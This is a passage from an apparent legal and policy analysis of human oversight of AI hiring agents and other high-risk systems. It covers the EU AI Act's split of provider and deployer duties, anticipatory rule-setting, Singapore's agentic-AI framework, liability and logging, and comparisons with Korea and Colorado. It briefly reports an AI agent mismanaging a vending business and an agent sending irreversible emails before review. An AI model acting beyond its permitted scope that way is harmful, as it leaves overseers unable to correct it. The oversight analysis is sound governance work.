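The stop function is less useful when actions are irreversible. If the agent works through a day's applications in ten minutes, a recruiter who checks every hour will usually find the emails already sent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill-switch, which shuts a system down when certain events occur, requires someone to specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent that meets new situations. Rolling back to an earlier state, the other standard remedy, requires a safe state to return to, and deleting a rejection letter from the employer's records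 doesn't remove it from the applicant's inbox.

Agents can also do most of a job well and fail in odd ways at the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at *The Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. These were 2025 models, and newer ones are far more capable, but the case still shows why a good trial in one workplace is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another. An employer whose agent performed well when hiring warehouse staff should test it again before using it to hire nurses.

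Closer review would catch more of these failures, but an agent that waits for approval at every step saves little work. The employer therefore has a commercial reason to review less.

### How often people review or interrupt agents

Some of the best data on real use come from software development. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people supervise its programming agent, Claude Code. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. New users let it proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

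The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus about 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be better oversight. But the figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed.

Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and about 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and a person who appears to be involved may not be checking anything.

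The data are from early 2026 or before, come from a company reporting on its own product, and mostly concern work that is easy to undo, such as code, which programmers can restore to an earlier version. If 0.8% of the hiring agent's 20,000 daily steps were irreversible, a recruiter could review all 160 in under three hours, at a minute each. But if every application ends with an email to the applicant, at least 1,000 steps a day are irreversible, and reviewing them at the same pace takes about 17 hours.

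### Whether the deployer's duties are too light

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act puts too little of this burden on deployers. In their view, providers must design for oversight and specify measures, but deployers have only minimal obligations to carry those measures out. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) as passive observation, plus suspension when a risk arises. The only explicit oversight duty they find for deployers is to assign competent people. They question this light approach because deployers are closest to what the system actually does.

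Part of this criticism goes too far, because Article 26(1) binds the deployer to the oversight measures in the instructions for use. If the builder's manual requires a recruiter to approve every rejection email, an employer that sends them automatically is in breach. Gardhouse and colleagues reply in effect that the general duty does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. That doubt is fair for a measure such as a round-the-clock monitoring team, but much less so for a simple approval step.

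The criticism is stronger when the instructions do not cover a use, which is more likely with agents. The maker of a ranking tool can foresee most of what its customers will do with it, but the builder of a flexible agent cannot list every task. An employer that connects the agent to a new register may find nothing about registers in the instructions on which its monitoring duty is based. The fundamental rights impact assessment does not help much either, because Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as a one-off or periodic exercise, while an agent's behaviour can change from week to week.

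The gap is smaller for an employer that builds its own agent, because it also has the provider's duties. An employer that buys a flexible agent with a manual that contains few instructions has the lightest duties.

### Rules fixed before the agent acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop a fuller proposal from Baum and Laux's anticipatory mode, in which people limit a system's behaviour before it runs. They argue that reacting to an agent's actions is no longer enough. Their example is an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, answering messages, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests, dozens of items an hour. If she approved every item, she would gain little from the agent, but if she only checked overall patterns occasionally, a confidential result might already have gone to a journalist.

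They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, a structured set of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter to her. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the agenda for the next round. She can still intervene while the agent is working, but mainly when a condition she set in advance is met.

The idea draws on research into supervising automated machinery, which divides the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the weakest of the five when the machine is an AI agent, so the proposal shifts effort to planning and teaching before the agent acts, and to learning afterwards.

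Managers delegate to people in much the same way, but can rely on shared understanding. A new recruiter picks up from colleagues that the company cares about its reputation among nurses. Baum and colleagues argue that an agent has no such background, so the employer has to spell out these broader aims. They give the example of a self-driving car that brakes and merges perfectly but ignores the driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A hiring agent could likewise fill every post on time while treating applicants in ways the employer would not accept.

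For the hiring agent, the agenda might look like this:

- The agent may rank and invite applicants but may not reject anyone.
- All emails wait as drafts until a recruiter releases them.
- If the register does not recognise a diploma, the agent passes the file to a recruiter.
- If the share of women above the cut-off falls below a set level, the agent pauses.

If the conditions send 40 of the 1,000 files to a recruiter, reading them at three minutes each takes two hours. Releasing the drafts takes more time. The employer should still add a random sample, since the conditions catch only problems that someone thought of.

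The proposal can fail at four points, which Baum and colleagues call specification, translation, compliance and inspection. The employer may write the wrong rule, the software may implement it badly, the agent may not follow it, or nobody may read the logs afterwards. For the most important rules, technical limits are safer than written ones because they do not depend on the model following them. For example, the employer can give the agent an email account without permission to send rejections, rather than only instructing it not to send them.

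Baum and colleagues also discuss the risk that an agenda creates an illusion of control. An employer with 30 pages of rules and no one reading the logs would be an example. They argue that whoever sets the agenda must answer morally for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Legal liability is a separate question.

The proposal fits Article 14 reasonably well as an addition to other measures. The article requires that people be able to oversee a system while it is in use, and Baum and colleagues treat setting the agenda and inspecting the results as part of each run. But Article 14(4) also requires that an overseer be able to override and stop the system, so rules written in advance could not replace those controls.

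The builder and the employer would have to share the work. The builder can supply controls for permissions, delays and alerts, but only the employer knows which diplomas its hospitals accept. If the builder's conformity assessment did not cover changes to the agent's rules, an employer that rewrites them may be making a substantial modification. The builder should therefore list the settings that customers may change and test the agent across the full range of those settings. An employer that stays within that range would remain a deployer.

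### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority put several of these ideas into official guidance in January 2026, when it published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It covers assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

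To limit risks in advance, an organisation restricts which tools and data an agent can reach. It then decides when a person must approve an action, for example before a high-stakes or irreversible one, such as a payment. The framework also recommends checking regularly whether this oversight still works, because people who receive many approval requests tend to accept them out of habit. As technical controls, organisations test agents before use, introduce them gradually and monitor them afterwards.

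Singapore's guidance gives deployers a more concrete list of tasks than Article 26 of the AI Act does. An employer that followed it would have to decide where approval is necessary, even if the builder's manual did not cover this. The AI Act leaves much of that decision to the provider but enforces its duties with fines. An EU employer can use Singapore's approach to fill gaps in a manual, but doing so would not give it a presumption of compliance.

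The framework also goes further on end users, asking organisations to tell them what an agent can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong, and to train staff who use agents in their work. For a hiring manager, that training could cover why "fill this post by Friday" is a risky instruction to give an agent that can send invitations on its own.

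## Who answers when oversight fails

An unfair rejection can have several causes. The recruiter may have approved the list too quickly, the employer may have given her no time to check it, and the vendor may have built a control that did not work. The law treats these three parties very differently.

### Responsible, accountable and liable

The recruiter is responsible for checking the CV ranker's results. Her employer is accountable for how she checks them, which means it must justify the arrangement to an authority that can penalise it. Whoever is liable must compensate the applicant for her loss.

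An employer can be accountable without being liable. If it appoints untrained people to oversee an AI ranking system, it breaches Article 26(2) of the AI Act even if the system makes no mistakes, so it could owe a fine but no compensation. An employer that complies fully with the AI Act could still have to compensate a woman whom the system ranked lower because of her sex, because EU discrimination law applies independently.

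An employer remains accountable for a task it delegates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reviews 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day and approves the harmful ones along with the rest. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the organisation is still accountable for the processing, regardless of who approved the proposals. The book treats the approvals as evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly. It adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

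Companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming the software either. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay.

### Fines for providers and deployers

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, as amended, a provider that breaches its duties and a deployer that breaches Article 26 face the same maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the Digital Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger firms.

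Suppose the vendor has 150 staff and a turnover of €40 million, and the employer has a turnover of €2 billion. The vendor's maximum fine is €1.2 million and the employer's is €60 million, fifty times as much, even though only the vendor can repair the software, which hundreds of employers may use. The vendor may worry more about losing customers than about the fine.

These are upper limits. The authority must consider, among other things, how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, what precautions the company had taken and whether the company reported the breach itself. The last factor gives an employer some reason to look for faults in its own oversight.

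Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus also added a fine for breaching Article 25(2) or (4). An original provider that refuses to help the company taking over its role now risks the same penalty as a provider that sells a badly designed system.

Article 99's list of fines omits the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment and the duty to explain decisions, so any penalty for breaching them depends on each member state. Member states also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may face a smaller fine than a private one, or none. None of these fines applies to a recruiter who merely does her job, because she is neither a provider nor a deployer.

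A rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take her complaint into account, but the article gives her no right to compensation.

### What the applicant can claim

For compensation, the GDPR is more useful. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The employer is normally the controller, because it chose to rank applicants by machine, and the vendor that hosts the ranking system is its processor. If the vendor uses the CVs to improve its product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use.

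Under Article 82 of the GDPR, an applicant can claim compensation for financial loss and non-material damage such as distress. She must show that she suffered damage, though it need not be serious. The controller is liable for unlawful processing unless it proves that it is not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The processor is liable only if it breached the GDPR's specific duties for processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can then recover the other's share.

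Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most systems listed in Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

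Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right. If the software effectively decided alone, the applicant can use the GDPR to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 86 therefore matters most when a recruiter played a real part in the decision.

The start date of the right under Article 86 is less clear. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the Omnibus postponed Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But the exemption for older systems covers the whole regulation, and every ranker now in use reached the market before the start date of the high-risk rules. An applicant rejected today can therefore hardly rely on Article 86.

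### Product liability covers injuries, not lost jobs

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that claimants benefit because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link, for instance when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

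The directive will rarely help a rejected applicant. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to private property and the loss of private data. Its recitals state that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. The directive matters much more for products that can injure people, such as the smart insulin pump in AESIA's guide.

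Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Some may miss the deadline, as often happens with directives. A directive does not itself impose duties on private companies, so a patient in a country that has not adopted it must rely on that country's existing law. Courts there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

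### When no usable override exists

Suppose the vendor's screen has a button for raising a score, but the program that sends the rejection letters uses the original score. A recruiter uses the button to move a nurse from place 612 to place 40, and the nurse still gets a rejection letter.

The vendor has breached Article 14 and risks a fine, because the recruiter could not actually override the result. The employer has probably not breached the AI Act at first, since it assigned competent people and followed the manual. But once someone notices that promoted applicants keep receiving rejections, the employer must report the fault and suspend the ranker.

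The employer's position is weaker under the GDPR. If corrections have no effect, the software decides alone, which Article 22 forbids unless an exception applies. The employer can blame the broken button, but it chose the ranker and never tested the button, so it will struggle to prove that it is not in any way responsible. It could have tested the button by entering a dummy application, raising its score and checking which letter was sent.

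As a processor, the vendor is liable to the nurse if it departed from the employer's instructions. The employer can make a departure easier to prove by requiring the vendor, in the data processing agreement, to act on every correction a recruiter enters.

If the deployer answered the nurse's Article 86 request honestly, it would tell her that the software ranked her 612th, that a recruiter disagreed and that the correction failed. That reply would be strong evidence for her claim.

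If a patient were injured because an insulin pump's stop button failed, the patient could claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. A court would presume that the pump was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Even if a nurse had also reacted too slowly, the manufacturer would owe the patient the same amount, because the directive does not reduce liability when a third party contributed to the harm.

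### When nobody has time to use the override

In the second case, the button works and the manual limits each recruiter to 150 files a day, but the employer gives one recruiter all 1,000. The employer has breached Article 26, both by ignoring the instructions and by failing to support its overseer. The vendor has done what the AI Act requires, unless it knew its customers were too small to keep to the limit.

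The employer could also be answerable under the GDPR, because after the SCHUFA judgment a court could treat the ranking itself as an unlawful automated decision. The vendor followed the employer's instructions, so it would probably owe the applicants nothing.

This employer could most easily mislead people in its explanation under Article 86. "A recruiter reviewed your application" would be literally true but would hide the ranking's role. A meaningful answer would mention that the recruiter confirmed nearly every result and had less than half a minute for each. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written for Austria's social affairs ministry, gives guidance on such replies.

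Article 99 sets a separate fine for giving misleading information, but only in replies to authorities and the bodies that certify products. An applicant who doubts the employer's answer is better off complaining to the market surveillance authority, which can ask the employer the same question under threat of a fine.

The Product Liability Directive does not make deployers liable. If a hospital told one nurse to watch 60 insulin pumps and a patient was harmed, the patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The pump's manufacturer might still be liable, because the directive judges a product by its reasonably foreseeable use. An alarm that gives nurses five seconds to react is a design fault even on a normally staffed ward.

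### When the manual hides a weakness

In the third case, the vendor knows from its tests that the error rate on scanned CVs is 23%, but the manual reports only the overall rate of 5%. An employer that screens 100 scanned CVs a day would get about 5,000 wrong verdicts in a year of 220 working days.

The vendor has breached Article 13, and the authority can increase the fine if the omission was deliberate. The employer followed the vendor's instructions and has a good defence under the AI Act, though a recruiter who checked a sample of scanned CVs might have noticed the problem.

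Under the GDPR, applicants can still claim from the employer first, because it is the controller. Since the vendor concealed the fault, the employer has its best chance in this case of proving that it is not responsible. If it cannot prove this, it has to pay and then try to recover the money from the vendor. The GDPR's rule for sharing compensation helps only if the vendor is also liable under the GDPR, and a misleading manual does not clearly breach a processor's duties. The employer may therefore have to rely on its sales contract.

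The right to an explanation does little for the applicant here, because the employer can pass on only what it knows. The employer would tell her in good faith that the ranker has an error rate of 5%, and Article 86 gives her no right to information from the vendor.

Product liability would work best in the case of the pump. If the manufacturer knew that the glucose sensor misread in cold weather, the patient could ask the court to order it to disclose the test results. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume a defect. A warning in the manual would not necessarily have protected the manufacturer either, because under the directive's recitals warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Article 14 follows the same principle.

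### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves open

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for harm that product liability does not cover. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that the provider had not designed the system for effective oversight, or that the deployer had ignored the instructions for use, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the system's output. This would have directly linked the separate duties of providers and deployers under the AI Act to liability for damages.

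The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, nothing has replaced it.

The proposed directive might not have helped the rejected nurse much. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that they had a "human in the loop". The nurse might well have fallen outside the directive, because a recruiter was involved between the ranking and the rejection letter. The paper also reports complaints from citizens' groups that the proposal protected trade secrets better than claimants.

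Under ordinary national law, she has to prove a breach, a loss and a causal link between them. The loss is hard to prove in hiring. Even if the recruiter had invited her, she would have been one of 50 people competing for a single job, so she lost, on average, a 2% chance of getting it. At a salary of €36,000, that chance is worth €720 for the first year.

She is much better off under discrimination law. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice held that a job applicant who suffers sex discrimination can claim compensation without proving that the employer was at fault. An employer therefore cannot escape such a claim by showing that it trusted the software in good faith. National law may cap the amount at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination. That cap would be €9,000 in this example, more than 12 times the value of the lost chance.

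The vendor and the employer can settle the rest by contract. The vendor could promise to reimburse the employer for any compensation it owes because of a faulty control, or to pay a fixed sum whenever an override fails. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 contracts will decide whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. It shows that the value of such a promise depends on the country. English courts enforce an agreed sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, while German courts cannot reduce a penalty that a merchant has promised.

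An indemnity also helps only if the vendor can pay it. If 5,000 applicants each won €1,000, the employer would seek €5 million from a vendor with a turnover of €40 million. Insurance might have covered this, but insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so an employer that relies on an indemnity should ask to see the vendor's insurance policy.

### Logs as evidence

All these claims depend on someone being able to reconstruct what happened. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider after the sale and by the deployer. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must also identify the people who checked each match. Providers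 of hiring systems have to work out what is relevant to record.

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is short, since people can often claim compensation years later. The AI Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an employer may keep the logs longer, but the GDPR requires it to have a reason and to delete personal data it no longer needs.

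Even a complete log may not show whether a person could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, examines what a record must contain to show this. A person could have intervened only if they had the authority to do so at that moment and enough time to use it. An ordinary log lists actions and times, so it can be accurate and tamper-proof without containing either fact. Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires more than an ordinary log, and has planned an experiment with expert panels but not yet reported results.

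Applied to the three failures, the problem looks like this:

| Failure | What an ordinary log shows | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The override had no effect | A recruiter changed the score, and a rejection followed | The software's design, to show which score the mailing program read |
| Nobody had time | One account confirmed 1,000 results in a day | Staff rosters, to show how many people shared the account and what other work they had |
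| The manual hid a weakness | The ranker gave scanned CVs low scores | The vendor's test reports, to show what it knew and when |

A log with no overrides is particularly ambiguous. If a recruiter usually disagrees with 10% of results and judges each file separately, the chance that she would accept 200 in a row is less than one in a billion. Such a log would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong, but nobody could tell from it whether the override button was missing, her manager had discouraged overrides or she had stopped reading the files.

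*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* uses an invented hiring process to argue that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough. It proposes that logs also record when authority passes between people and software, when someone carries out a check, and who is responsible for the final decision. The vendor would have to build this logging into the ranking software, and the employer would have to enter some of the facts, such as who was on duty.

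In practice, a system's logs may not identify the person using it. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that added detailed tracing to its AI product, but the tracing identifies only the customer organisation, not the individual user. Adding names would require technical changes and might conflict with privacy. *Agentic process evidence* reports that a security standard from the software group OWASP calls for more detailed logs, which record who approved a security-critical action, when, and with what result.

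Logs that name the overseer can help or harm her. They can show that she had 1,000 files on the day she missed the nurse, but they also give her employer a record with her name beside every mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", reversing the role of a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier disasters, gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, people blame the nurse for not catching it.

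Elish observed that the autopilot in the Air France crash had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so only the pilots seemed to have failed. A CE marking could have the same effect. If the ranker has passed its conformity assessment and the manual describes a working override, the recruiter who didn't use it looks obviously to blame.

The best-known case involving AI is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car in self-driving mode hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

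The same investigation found many failures at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. It had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked recordings of the operators. The board listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and its weak oversight of operators as contributing factors.

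A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, so the case doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly. But Uber's choices had made her inattention more likely and more dangerous, and she was the only one to face criminal charges.

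Experiments suggest that this pattern extends beyond courts. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) compared judgements of two-person teams with judgements of teams of one person and one AI. The tasks were identical, and the scenarios gave no reason to favour either team member. People assigned more responsibility to the human when the teammate was an AI.

Other findings are mixed. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than its human co-driver when both made a mistake, but Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more. In another experiment, participants who read about AI failures blamed the AI but did not extend that blame to the company, programmers or users behind it. Blaming software gains an applicant nothing, because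 software has no money, so it matters where jurors put the AI's share of the blame once the law removes the AI as an option, which the mock-juror study tests.

### Whether clear duties protect the overseer

A defender of the AI Act could reply that its division of duties prevents crumple zones. The fines apply to companies. The employer must give the overseer competence, authority and support, so it cannot appoint someone and blame her later. The vendor must build a control that works. If these are missing, the company that failed to provide them is responsible under the law.

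The reply is right about fines and mostly right about compensation. In the first and third failures, the recruiter has a clear defence, because the button did not work or the manual was misleading. Some countries protect employees further. German labour courts, for example, limit how much employees must repay their employer for careless mistakes at work.

The second failure is harder to judge because the documents that prove the employer complied with Article 26 also make the mistake look like the recruiter's. The employer has a certificate showing that she completed her training, a job description that lets her overrule the ranker, and a log in which she confirmed the nurse's rejection. If the employer kept no record of her workload, she will struggle to prove that she had no time.

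In the Uber case, Uber both developed and operated the car, so under the AI Act's definitions it would have been both provider and deployer, with no doubt about which company had to act. That clarity could have led to a fine for Uber, but it would not have prevented the prosecution of Vasquez, because the Act does not limit criminal law. The Act also does not stop an employer from dismissing an overseer after a scandal.

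Clear duties help an overseer most when she can prove that her employer broke them. The employer should record how many files each recruiter receives and how long she has to review them. A recruiter with an impossible workload should report it in writing, because a written complaint about having 27 seconds per file makes her much harder to blame. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

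### Workday and the Minab strike

The outcome of two current disputes depends on the claim that a human was in control. In the first, Derek Mobley is suing Workday, a US company whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. He says its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Most hiring discrimination suits target the employer rather than its software supplier.

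Workday replied that its tools do not make hiring decisions. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson told the technology site ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Workday also says that its software looks only at qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

Judge Rita Lin has let the case continue several times. In 2024 she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed the claim that it acted as the employers' agent and so counted as an employer itself. The evidence included a rejection that Mobley said arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 she let an age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over.

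Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Lin refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint on 22 June 2026. She allowed the claim that the software used employment gaps as a proxy for disability, and dismissed only a claim about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds. She also accepted that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, she did so because the plaintiffs alleged that the screening decisions originated in California.

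The ruling decided only which claims could proceed, not whether Workday discriminated. But it shows that a vendor cannot end a case early just by saying that its customers decide. If software sent the overnight rejection without anyone reading the file, the customer had only nominal control over the decision. The parties can now test whether that happened with evidence such as time stamps and the settings each employer chose.

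The second dispute is about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is at least one target every 86 seconds on average, though several teams may have worked in parallel.

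Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

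These explanations can all be partly true. If the records still listed the school as a military site, the software could have processed them correctly and still recommended a wrong target. A commander who relied on that recommendation would have made the final decision, but possibly without the time or information to question it. This resembles the second and third failures of the CV ranker together, but it involves more parties, from the intelligence analysts and the model company to Palantir and the officers who approved the strike.

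The two disputes differ most in who can examine the evidence. Mobley can ask a court to make Workday hand over its records. The Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab by 26 November 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much each failure contributed. The AI Act would not help them either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

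## Other ways to divide the duty

Whether outsiders can find out why oversight failed depends partly on how the law divides the work. Legislators and scholars have devised several alternatives to the AI Act's split, which differ in who holds the duty, who has the knowledge to carry it out, and who can check the result.

### Medical devices: duties on the manufacturer

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) places its main duties on the manufacturer, the company that markets a device under its own name. According to *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the MDR defines the "user" as the individual who operates the device and gives that person no regulatory duties. A nurse who ignores an insulin pump's alarm may be negligent under national law, but she doesn't breach the MDR.

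Under EU medical device law, the manufacturer must reduce the risk of user error in advance, taking into account the users' training and where they will use the device. For riskier devices, an outside body checks the manufacturer's work before they are sold. This puts the duty on the company that knows the device best, but that company can't see whether a hospital has one nurse watching 60 pumps. Member states fill part of this gap. Germany, for example, allows only people with suitable training or experience to operate medical devices.

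For medical devices that contain AI, the AI Act will also place duties on the hospital. As the deployer, the hospital will have to assign competent overseers. In a small practice, one doctor may be both deployer and overseer. These duties start on 2 August 2028, so in December 2026 the MDR's approach is still in force.

It may also outlast that date. The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of most of the AI Act, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed doing much the same for medical devices. Hogan Lovells thinks human oversight would probably remain a core principle for AI devices under that proposal. But if the principle bound only manufacturers, it would not require hospitals to have enough nurses on the ward.

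A manufacturer can influence working conditions only through the product. Under the same model, a hiring software vendor could lock a recruiter's account after 150 files a day. The limit would be crude because the vendor can't tell whether the recruiter also spent six hours interviewing, and the employer could open a second account for her.

### South Korea: the same duty for several businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and a government agency published practical guidelines for operators of "high-impact" AI the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. High-impact AI is roughly equivalent to the EU's high-risk class and includes AI used for hiring and lending. It also includes AI used to assess school pupils, according to the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Framework Act on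 the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, Article 34 of South Korea's AI Framework Act requires businesses that provide high-impact AI, or incorporate it into their own products or services, to "ensure human supervision and oversight". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), which compares the act with EU law, translates the duty as "human management and supervision". Neither version separates designing a system for oversight from staffing that oversight.

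If a recruitment agency builds the vendor's CV ranker into a service it sells to employers, the vendor and the agency must both ensure supervision. If nobody checks the rankings, neither can defend itself by saying the task belonged to the other. But each may assume the other is doing it, the same risk Gaube and colleagues found with two appointed overseers.

The duty is less clear for an employer that buys the ranker to fill its own vacancies. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes the Act's duties as falling on businesses that "develop and deploy" high-impact AI. But this employer neither provides the ranker nor builds it into anything it sells, so under the wording of Article 34 it may have no oversight duty. If so, Korean law would resemble the MDR in not covering the organisation closest to the applicants.

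The Korean approach makes some checks easier. According to Asia Business Daily, the government's draft decree of November 2025 required operators to publish their main measures, including those on supervision, except for trade secrets. An applicant or a journalist could compare the promised supervision with what actually happened. A company could also ask the government whether its system counted as high-impact and get an answer within 30 days. Checks on a system's effects are weaker, since businesses need only "make efforts" to assess its impact on fundamental rights beforehand (Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026)).

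### Colorado: review when someone asks

Colorado divides duties between a "developer" and a "deployer", much as the EU does, but requires less of both. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced the Colorado AI Act of 2024 a few weeks before that law was due to start, so the older law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new duties begin on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

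The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. This includes a tool whose ranking affects who gets an interview, even if a recruiter makes the decision. The developer must tell the deployer about the tool's intended uses, its known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its results. But these documentation duties don't require the developer to build an override or a stop function.

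The deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. That person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The definition of this review is more precise than anything in Article 26 of the AI Act. The reviewer must have the training for the job and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, know the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and not "default to the system output". A recruiter who looked at the score without opening the CV would not meet these requirements.

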